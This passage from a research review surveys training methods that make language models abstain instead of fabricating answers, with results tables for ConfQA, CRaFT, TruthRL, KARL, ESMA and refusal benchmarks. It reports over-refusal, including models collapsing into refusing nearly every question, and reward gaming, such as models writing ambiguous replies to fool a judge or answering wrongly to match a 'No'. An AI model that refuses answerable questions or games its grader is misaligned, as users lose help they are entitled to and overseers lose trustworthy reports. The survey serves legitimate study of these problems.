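| Reference answer as the target for every question | 48.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% |

The instruction did not lower the original model's error rate here, but it had a strong effect after fine-tuning. Most of the caution that ConfQA learned depended on the instruction, so developers can turn that caution on or off by including or omitting it. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model gave 8.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the original and only 3 fewer correct ones. Adding it cut wrong answers by another 12 and correct ones by another 17.5. Omitting the instruction after training therefore suits a developer who mainly wants to preserve correct answers.

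Training on MMLU made the model refuse nearly everything. Huang and colleagues suspect that the variety of tasks in MMLU lowered the model's confidence overall, whereas training on single facts teaches it more precisely what to doubt. The multiple-choice format may also matter, because a model trained to doubt its choice among four options might handle open questions badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the subject matter and the format together.

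The last row is strong evidence for including the "unsure" targets. When the model was trained on the reference answer to every question, with no expressions of doubt, it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as the original model and no more correct ones.

Huang and colleagues also trained a model with labels similar to those of Cheng and colleagues, which required at least four consistent answers out of five. It answered 17.0% of DBpedia questions correctly and 1.5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, it gave 14.5 fewer correct answers than ConfQA and avoided fewer than 4 wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

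The side effects were small on tasks other than answering short questions. Without the instruction, ConfQA scored about the same as the original model on MMLU. When it wrote biographies, 42% of its claims were correct, up from 35%, though it declined to write one for 13% of the people.

#### Searching when the model is unsure

Abstaining does less harm if the system has another way to find the answer. In ConfRAG, the system starts a search while the model tries to answer the question. If the model gives an answer, the system stops the search and returns that answer. If the model is unsure, the system waits for the search and has a model write an answer from the results. The system always uses search for questions about changing facts. Since an over-refusal then delays the answer but a fabrication still reaches the user, it makes sense for the first model to be cautious.

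On SimpleQA, searching for every question gave 78.1% correct answers and 10.5% wrong ones. Searching only when ConfQA was unsure gave 77.2% correct and 11.5% wrong, but saved little time because ConfQA was unsure about 93% of the questions. On CRAG, searching only when ConfQA was unsure gave slightly higher accuracy than searching every time (62.3% against 61.1%) and cut the median wait from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

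The headline accuracy of over 95% assumes that search always finds the right answer. In the CRAG test, 23.5% of the final answers were wrong. ConfQA's own answers account for only about 4 percentage points of that, and the rest came from the search side. The reduction in unnecessary searches is also uncertain, because it is over 30% in the abstract but 5% to 19% in the results section.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

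Zhu and colleagues propose that over-refusal arises partly because similar questions in the training data get opposite labels. For example, a model may answer "Chicago" when asked where O'Hare International Airport is and also when asked where Chicago Rockford International Airport is, but the reference answer to the second question is Rockford. The training target is then "Chicago" for the first question and "I don't know" for the second. If the model represents the two questions almost identically, training on the second can make it refuse the first.

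The other proposed cause is that labels go out of date during fine-tuning. Asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", a model first answers 1, but during fine-tuning it starts to favour the correct answer, 3. Its training label for that question is still a refusal. To see how common this is, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on exam questions it already answered well. Among questions where the model had given the right option less than a 50% chance, that probability rose for 69%. The rise from 42 to 67 correct answers on ParaRel after ordinary fine-tuning fits this explanation, although a higher probability doesn't always produce a correct answer.

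Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how much its answers agree.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it knows best, then measure its accuracy on every question again.
3. Discard any unknown question on which the copy did at least as well as the original.
4. Keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers.
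5. Fine-tune the original model on these, with "I don't know" as the target for the unknown ones.

On TriviaQA, the results per 100 questions were:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Standard refusal training | 41.3 | 18.3 | 40.4 |
| CRaFT without steps 2 and 3 | 45.2 | 20.5 | 34.3 |
| CRaFT | 38.5 | 12.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
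| Standard refusal training | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT without steps 2 and 3 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT made both models refuse more questions than standard refusal training did, and they gave fewer correct answers in seven of the eight comparisons across four question sets. But CRaFT's refusals were more selective. If the standard Llama 2 model had refused as often as CRaFT by dropping extra answers at random, it would have given about 36 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, compared with CRaFT's 38.5 and 12.9.

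These results support the explanation based on similar questions more than the one based on outdated labels. Filtering by consistency alone gave each model about 4 more correct answers than standard training, but also more wrong ones. Adding the filter for outdated labels then lowered the number of correct answers by about 6, whereas it should have risen if those labels were causing many of the over-refusals.

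The mix of examples is a simpler possible cause. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer in all their refusal training, although the original Llama 3 model got two thirds of the TriviaQA test questions right. When a model can't tell two questions apart, a mix like this favours refusing both.

Step 4 also has the drawback that it can leave false beliefs uncorrected. When the model answers an unknown question consistently, it holds a false belief, such as placing Rockford's airport in Chicago every time. CRaFT tends to drop these questions, which removes the conflict with O'Hare, but the model may still state the false belief with confidence.

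Zhu and colleagues score models with a formula that gives zero to a model that refuses at random. On Natural Questions, which they did not use in training, Llama 3 scored 0.4 with CRaFT and −0.1 with standard refusal training. It scored 5.0 with only an instruction to admit ignorance, so neither kind of training helped it choose which of these questions to refuse.

### A don't-know token and weighted examples

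In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen, Dobler and colleagues instead added a special don't-know token to the model's vocabulary. According to *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, their method shifts some of the probability in the training targets to this token when the model's prediction conflicts with the target. A later method, SEAL, does so whenever the model's most probable next token is wrong. If the reference answer is Miami and the model favours New York, the target might become 70% Miami and 30% the don't-know token. Developers don't have to label whole questions as known or unknown, but the model decides at each token instead of once per question.

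*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* combines a don't-know token with labels for whole questions. The researchers ask the model each question five times, with different solved examples each time, and another language model judges the answers. If *s* is the share judged correct, the question has this weight in training:

weight = (5*s* + 1) / 6

A question that the model always gets right has a weight of 1. One that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6, which limits how much the model learns from answers it doesn't know. Only the questions it never gets right have the don't-know token after the reference answer.

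A 3-billion-parameter Llama model marked far fewer of its correct answers as unsure after this method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, than after R-Tuning. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the share was 11%, compared with 50% after R-Tuning. The shares were 22% and 75% on medical exam questions, and 4% and 44% on school science questions.

Most of the improvement on HaluEval seems to come from the labels, because a looser definition of "known" makes the model less hesitant however the questions are weighted. With all questions weighted equally, the method still marked only 22% of correct answers. It labels a question unknown only if the model fails it five times, which happened for 48% of the HaluEval questions. Using a single random answer, as in R-Tuning, would have labeled about 69% unknown.

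The model also used information in the prompt, although its training questions came without documents. When the researchers supplied a relevant paragraph with each HaluEval question, the model marked only 3.5% of its correct answers as unsure.

### Keeping or removing the reference answer

The padding version of R-Tuning and the weighted method keep the reference answers to unknown questions, and SEAL keeps them at reduced weight. The other methods remove them. Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping them because replacing them discards useful training data, and because developers can choose a threshold later if the model gives both an answer and a verdict. The argument against keeping them is that the model learns to produce answers it doesn't know, which risks guessing and interference.

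*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tests the choice most directly, by putting the don't-know token after the answer, before it or in place of it. The published percentages for HaluEval give the following results per 100 questions, if any response with the token counts as an abstention:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| SEAL | 28 | 47 | 25 |
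| R-Tuning, padding | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| Weighted, token after the answer | 26 | 31 | 43 |
| Weighted, token before the answer | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| Weighted, token instead of the answer | 21 | 16 | 63 |

The researchers prefer to put the token after the answer, partly because accuracy is then 29.8%, compared with 21.2% when the token replaces the answer. But the 29.8% includes correct answers that the model marked as unsure. Their combined score also does not penalize wrong answers given without the token, which are the confident fabrications the training is meant to prevent.

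The ranking changes when those errors are penalized. Replacing the answer loses about 5 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids about 15 fabrications, so it is better when *c* exceeds about a third. The threshold is about 0.25 on the medical questions and about 0.7 on the science questions. On HaluEval, R-Tuning beats the weighted method with the token after the answer when *c* exceeds about 0.5, despite R-Tuning's many over-refusals.

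Putting the token before the answer gave almost the same counts as replacing the answer. The model separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well when it decided before answering as when it decided afterwards. It marked 77% of its wrong answers and 27% of its correct ones with the token first, compared with 56% and 11% with the token last. The two versions differ mostly in how cautious the model was, so this experiment gives little reason to think that deciding first is a disadvantage on short factual questions.

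Huang and colleagues' comparison also supports removing the reference answers to unknown questions. They trained models with R-Tuning and ConfQA on questions from the same source. On DBpedia, R-Tuning gave 24.5% correct and 7.7% wrong answers, compared with 31.5% and 5.2% for ConfQA. They suspect that the reference answers to unknown questions confused the R-Tuning model. Those answers may not be the only cause, because the two methods also use different prompts and have the model decide at different times.

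Keeping the answers lets a developer block the don't-know token and get an answer to every question. This is risky if only the verdict kept the model from guessing. When Huang and colleagues gave their R-Tuning model the DBpedia questions with no added prompt, it abstained on 6.7% of them, compared with 22.0% for the original model, and wrong answers rose from 26.0% to 39.7%.

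## Reinforcement learning of both steps

Labels for supervised fine-tuning can go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's current responses. The score for "I don't know" largely determines what the model learns about abstaining.

### Why a score for correct answers favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident fabrication partly to scores that give abstention no credit. It first explains why the original training on text leads to errors. A model that generated only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so where sorting is hard, the model must sometimes generate false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern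 connects a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstention. On such a benchmark, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. Developers keep whatever raises the score, so their models go on guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can consider it when deciding whether to answer.

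The link between benchmarks and training is the weakest premise. A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, and although Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select for these scores, they don't measure how much. A more direct test is to use the same score as the training reward. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Natural Questions, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Llama 3.1 8B went from abstaining on 6% of questions to none, as the argument predicts, but its wrong answers also fell, from 55.3% to 43.7%, because it answered many more questions correctly. Qwen2.5 7B, which had abstained on 32.5% of questions before training, also stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%.

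A model can also learn to guess without such a score. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on reference answers, both stopped abstaining altogether. Even with a better score, a model still has to work out which questions to abstain on. If it can hardly distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, its best policy may be to abstain on everything or on nothing.

### Comparing answers within a group

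Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use the simplest three-way reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question and each response competes with the others. Its advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

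Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a group of four contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.51, the abstention 0.30 and each wrong answer −0.90. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the abstention and the wrong answers would each get −0.58, so training would discourage them equally.

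With the three-way reward, the group average is negative whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. An abstention then has a positive advantage, so the model learns to abstain on questions where fewer than half of its answers are right. A group with an abstention and at least one correct answer can therefore encourage abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe all such groups as discouraging it. Abstention did fall in such groups during training.

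### TruthRL

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. A larger Llama model graded the answers. They instructed every model, including the untrained ones, to say "I don't know" when unsure. The table shows closed-book averages over the four sets, in percent. In rejection sampling, the researchers fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning, choosing examples that ended in a correct answer, or in "I don't know" if the model never found one.

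| | Llama: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 27.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
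| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The Llama model avoided about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only one correct answer. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have left about 19 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, so its refusals were highly selective. Qwen lost 4 correct answers and avoided 48 wrong ones. The losses of correct answers look larger compared with the models rewarded only for correct answers, which gave about 6 more correct answers with Llama and 10 more with Qwen.

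The drop in wrong answers reported in the abstract, from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for Llama on CRAG with search results supplied. Correct answers also rose in that test, from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without search results, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3% and correct ones from 40.1% to 38.7%. Without search results on MuSiQue, the hardest set, both trained models still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so refusing every question would have scored higher under their training reward.

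The method also depends on marking answers accurately. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, the Llama model that was given search results abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and gave almost no correct answers. A rule that rejects correct paraphrases makes answering look riskier than it is, which probably pushed the model to abstain.

### How training collapses into abstention

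Accurate marking doesn't always prevent this collapse. In a group of two wrong answers and two abstentions, with rewards of −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstention, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1. If the reward for abstention is −0.99 instead, the average is −0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, but the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards, so in groups like this a smaller reward for abstention doesn't weaken the push towards it.

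Rare abstentions are reinforced even more strongly. If one of eight responses is an abstention and the rest are wrong, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38.

This is the right lesson for a question the model can't answer. But all questions share the same weights, so the model may also become more likely to abstain on questions it can answer. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from both models. Among the groups of responses that affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so early training mostly pushes the model towards abstaining.

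When the researchers trained Llama on Natural Questions in batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained on everything. All the rewards in a group were then equal, so every advantage was zero and the model had nothing left to learn from. They call this the "abstention trap". With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training.

TruthRL also used batches of 64, but its models didn't collapse in this way. They reasoned before answering and were trained on CRAG, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs to give short answers to Natural Questions without reasoning. Either difference might explain the contrast. The collapse is therefore a possible but not inevitable result of the three-way reward.

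### How KARL avoids the collapse

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If any of the eight sampled responses is correct, correct answers receive a reward of 1, and wrong answers and abstentions receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive 1 and wrong answers receive −1. Whether a question counts as known therefore depends on the model's latest responses and can change as the model learns.

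This rule alone would not prevent the trap, since in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, the wrong answers still get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1. KARL therefore has two stages. The first stage uses the new rule for half of the training data and rewards only correct answers in the other half. In that other half, every response in a group with no correct answers gets a zero, so the group doesn't push the model towards abstention. The second stage uses the new rule for all the data, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

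The table gives the results on Natural Questions, in percent.

| | Llama: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 87.4 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
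| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL gives more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the original models. It also improved Llama's results on biomedical questions outside its training data, cutting wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5% and raising correct ones from 55.8% to 57.7%. Part of this improvement comes from training the model to answer better. The Llama model rewarded only for correct answers gave 13.6 more correct answers than KARL per 100 questions from Natural Questions, but also 27 more wrong ones.

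Whether KARL improves on the plain three-way reward depends on the ratio of the harm done by a wrong answer to the good done by a correct one. For Llama, KARL gives about 8 more correct answers and 5 more wrong ones, so it is better unless the ratio exceeds 1.5. For Qwen, it gives 14 more correct answers and 19 more wrong ones, so the three-way reward is better if the ratio exceeds about 0.75.

On a reliability score that values answering, KARL ranks first for both models on all four test sets, except that the three-way reward does better for Qwen on school science questions. Gao and colleagues calculate the score as

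reliability = (1 − *U*)(1 − *F*) + *UT*

*T* is the share of correct answers, *U* the share of abstentions and *F* the share of wrong answers. A model that abstains on every question scores zero. On Natural Questions, Qwen scores 51.3% with KARL and 26.0% with the three-way reward. The ranking reverses under *T* − *F*, which is 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the three-way reward.

KARL tolerates wrong answers because it gives abstention the same reward as a wrong answer when at least one of the eight answers in a group is correct. If the model gets a question right only 8.3% of the time, a group still has an even chance of containing a correct answer, so KARL encourages guessing on many questions that the model usually gets wrong.

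With four responses per question instead of eight, the Llama model abstained on 56.8% of questions and its correct answers fell to 32.2%. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, at least one response is correct in 83% of groups of eight but only 59% of groups of four, so smaller groups miss more of the questions the model can sometimes answer.

Training can also permanently eliminate abstention. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers throughout, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward. Training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time had nearly the same effect. The resulting model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

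Gao and colleagues also found that if a judge model classifies each response as correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learns to write ambiguous responses. The judge marks these as correct when they contain the answer and as abstentions when they don't. The researchers therefore search for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

### How large the reward for abstention should be

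In a group that also contains a correct answer, the size of the abstention reward does matter. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of *r* with two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical exam questions with four options and "I don't know" added as a fifth. The results are in percent.

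| Abstention reward | Chance needed to answer | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

With an abstention reward of −0.5, a blind guess among four options earns as much on average as abstaining, so there is no reason to abstain. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. That is the best policy for a model that is right about half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, since answering every question would earn about zero. At 0, Granite answered 21% of questions and got 71% of those right, so it had some ability to pick out questions it would get right.

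With the fifth option available, Qwen answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly before training. After training with a reward of 0, it answered 55.7% correctly and 27.0% wrongly, so it lost about ten correct answers per 100 questions with almost no reduction in wrong ones. With a reward of 0.3, it did better than random refusal, which would have left about 41 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

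Granite never learned to abstain on mathematics problems without answer options when trained with the reward of −0.25. Before training, it abstained on about 0.03% of these problems. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" on a random 30% of the training questions, then trained it with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. The resulting model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. The model without the first step got 66% right and 34% wrong. If it had refused 39% of its questions at random, it would have got about 40% right and 21% wrong. Teaching abstention on random questions therefore did more harm than random refusal, although the two models also trained with different abstention rewards.

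TruthRL's comparison on CRAG with search results supports a middle value for the abstention reward. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 prevented 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about 1 correct one. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 prevented only 3.6 more wrong answers and lost about 6 more correct ones.

### Training the two questions directly

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train models on almost exactly the two questions Shapiro proposed. They ask "Do you know the answer to the following question?", which the model answers Yes or No, and ask the question itself in a separate call, so neither response can depend on the other.

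The reward is one point for a correct answer plus one point if the decision matches the result. A Yes followed by a correct answer earns 2, a Yes followed by a wrong answer earns 0, and a No earns 1 either way.

This reward depends on two separate runs of the model, which Park and colleagues consider awkward for ordinary training. Their method, ESMA, uses an evolution strategy:

1. Make many copies of the model and add a little random noise to the weights of each one.
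2. Ask every copy both questions about a set of trivia items and add up its reward.
3. Rescale the copies' rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Shift the model's weights towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly.

In symbols, the update is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *α* (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *N* the number of copies, *ε*ᵢ the noise in copy *i*, *F*ᵢ its rescaled reward and *α* the step size. The process repeats for many generations.

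To measure self-knowledge, they use a statistic from psychology:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*r*) − Φ⁻¹(*w*)

As before, *r* is the share of correctly answered questions that get a Yes, and *w* is the share of wrongly answered questions that get a Yes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If *r* is 90% and *w* is 25%, *d′* is about 1.96. If the two shares are equal, *d′* is zero, so a model can't raise it just by saying Yes more often.

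ESMA raised *d′* on trivia from 0.20 to 0.93 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 0.29 to 1.02 for the 3-billion one and from 0.64 to 0.94 for the 7-billion one. Small Gemma and Llama models improved similarly. The published rates also give the outcome per 100 questions if a system shows the answer only after a Yes:

| | Correct, shown | Wrong, shown | Correct, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
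|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.0 | 28.8 | 17.9 | 28.3 |
| With ESMA | 24.3 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3 | 9.9 | 27.4 | 54.4 |
| With ESMA | 36.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 | 12.1 | 26.3 | 37.5 |
| With ESMA | 49.1 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 20.8 |

For the smallest model, training halved the number of wrong answers a user would see and left the number of correct ones almost unchanged. The two larger models output Yes more often after training, so users would see many more correct answers and somewhat more wrong ones. Over-refusal is still substantial. The smallest model outputs No for 42% of the questions it answers correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter model does so for 19%.

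#### Other wordings, question sets and languages

Park and colleagues also tested a single prompt containing the question and an instruction to return "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer. This setup is closer to a one-pass model and was never used in training. Training still raised agreement between abstention and correctness from 52% to 65% for the smallest model, from 60% to 78% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 67% for the 7-billion-parameter model. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, agreement fell from 85% to 83%.

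The improvement in *d′* also carried over to three other question sets in English and, more weakly, to Chinese, Korean and Spanish. But *d′* doesn't measure whether the model says Yes at the right level of confidence. In Chinese, the smallest model's *d′* rose from 0.08 to 0.29, but its decisions matched whether its answers were correct on only 8.4% of questions. Since it answered 5.9% correctly, it must have said Yes and answered wrongly on at least 85% of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues had the same difficulty, as their confidence rankings transferred better than the cut-off.

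### Whether the answers change to fit the decision

A model can make its decisions and results agree without gaining self-knowledge, by saying No to every question and then answering each one wrong. When Park and colleagues rewarded only agreement, the smallest model did almost this, answering "I don't know" to every factual question. With smaller training steps it no longer did this, but its accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%, while *d′* rose to 0.65.

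The full reward also includes a point for a correct answer, but this protects accuracy only partly. If the model gets a question right with probability *p*, saying Yes earns 2*p* on average, while saying No earns *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, whatever *p* is. So on questions where No is the better choice, the model loses nothing by answering incorrectly more often.

The smallest model's accuracy fell slightly, by one point on trivia and about two on each of the other English sets. Agreement on trivia rose by almost 16 points, so a net loss of correct answers can explain only a little of the improvement. Accuracy rose by 10 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by more than 15 for the 3-billion-parameter one. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model had been less accurate than the smallest one, so it was probably failing some questions for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

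These totals could still hide changes in individual answers, because a model might lose some correct answers and gain others. A direct check would compare the trained model's decisions with the original model's answers, question by question.

Another experiment kept accuracy almost constant. Park and colleagues first taught the smallest model half of a set of question-and-answer pairs about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the set to 51.6%. Training with ESMA on ordinary trivia then raised *d′* on the fictional questions from 0.20 to 0.65, with accuracy at 51.1%. They conclude that the model's Yes or No answers depend on what it has learned, not just on how familiar the terms are. That may be too strong, because an accuracy of about half suggests that the questions it answered correctly were mostly the ones it had been taught. If so, recognising a question from training would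 be enough for it to say Yes.

### Reward training and supervised training on the same model

Several of these studies also applied supervised methods to the same models. In the TruthRL experiments, Llama gave 11 more correct answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions with the three-way reward than with R-Tuning. Qwen gave 9 more correct answers but also about 2 more wrong ones. The R-Tuning models were trained on bare answers, whereas the reward-trained models practised reasoning, so the comparison partly measures the value of reasoning. Rejection sampling is a fairer comparison because it also trains on reasoning. With Llama, rejection sampling produced about as many correct answers as TruthRL but nearly three times as many wrong ones.

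Gao and colleagues trained models without reasoning and found the same advantage for Llama. On Natural Questions, the three-way reward gave 10 more correct answers and 7 fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning. With Qwen, the two methods performed similarly, since both made it refuse more than 80% of questions.

Park and colleagues compared methods for training the smallest Qwen model to decide whether it knows an answer. Supervised fine-tuning on Yes and No labels raised *d′* from 0.20 to 0.40, while GRPO raised it to 0.70 and ESMA to 0.93. If the system showed answers only after a Yes, users would see 12 correct and 11 wrong answers per 100 questions with supervised training, 22 and 14 with GRPO, and 24 and 14 with ESMA. Supervised training also lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points, while GRPO left it unchanged. GRPO's result weakens the case that this task needs an evolution strategy, but ESMA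 still did better and took less than a quarter of the computing time. GRPO also erased nearly all the fictional facts the model had just learned.

Reward training probably works better partly because the model learns from its current responses. Wei and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, using pairs of responses prepared in advance. With search results supplied, Llama answered 54.1% of questions wrongly before this training and 51.1% after it. Preparing new pairs from the latest version of the model reduced the figure to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. With TruthRL, which scores new responses throughout training, the figure was 18.8%.

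## Whether confident fabrication falls in independent tests

Researchers who introduce a training method also choose the test questions and prompts, and their models may have learned to abstain only under those conditions. Tests by other groups help check for this, but most compare finished models rather than one model before and after abstention training. They are therefore better evidence of how well models abstain than of how much the training helps.

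### Asking the refused questions again

Two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in which questions they refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on SimpleQA. Flash refused 42% of the questions and Flash Lite refused 41%, but Flash was much better at refusing the ones it would have got wrong. Measuring this requires finding out how a model would have answered the questions it refused.

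Pan and colleagues therefore test each model in two passes. In the first, the model can answer a question or return "UNANSWERED". In the second, it gets only the questions it refused and is told to answer every one. Each question then falls into one of four groups. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model answers 54 correctly and 10 wrongly, and it refuses 6 that it would have got right and 30 that it would have got wrong.

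They use these counts to estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

A single run doesn't reveal these probabilities. The method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model refuses when the first score exceeds one threshold, and would answer wrongly when the second exceeds another. The refusal and error rates determine the two thresholds, and the four counts then determine *ρ*. The last step converts *ρ* to a rank correlation:

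Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2)

In the example, 36 random refusals would include about 14 questions that the model would get wrong, but the model refuses 30 such questions. This gives a *ρ* of about 0.87 and an index of about 0.86.

The method depends on the second prompt not changing the answers. Pan and colleagues compared answers to questions that a model had answered under both prompts, and found that the two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time.

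### How well 16 models choose what to refuse

The table shows results for eight of the 16 models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The prompts invited refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer.

| SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 60% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 26% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 39% | 42% | 0.30 |
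| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 21% | 74% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 5% | 93% | 0.52 |

Even the best scores are far below the 0.86 in the invented example. If the model in that example had an index of 0.5 and still refused 36 questions, it would give about 46 correct and 18 wrong answers, compared with 38 correct and 26 wrong if it refused at random.

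Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, mostly because it refused to answer 85 of them. Its published scores imply that it would have got about 25 right if it had answered them all. If it had refused 85 at random, it would have given about 4 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 9 and 6. Compared with answering everything, it avoided about 69 errors and lost about 16 correct answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

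Changing the prompt's wording had little effect on how well models chose what to refuse. Pan and colleagues gave each model four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. For the five models they report in detail, the standard deviation across the four prompts was 39% of the mean for refusal rates but only 9% for the index. For Gemma 3 12B, the weakest of the five, the index varied by 23%. An instruction to be cautious can therefore reduce wrong answers without making a model better at choosing what to refuse.

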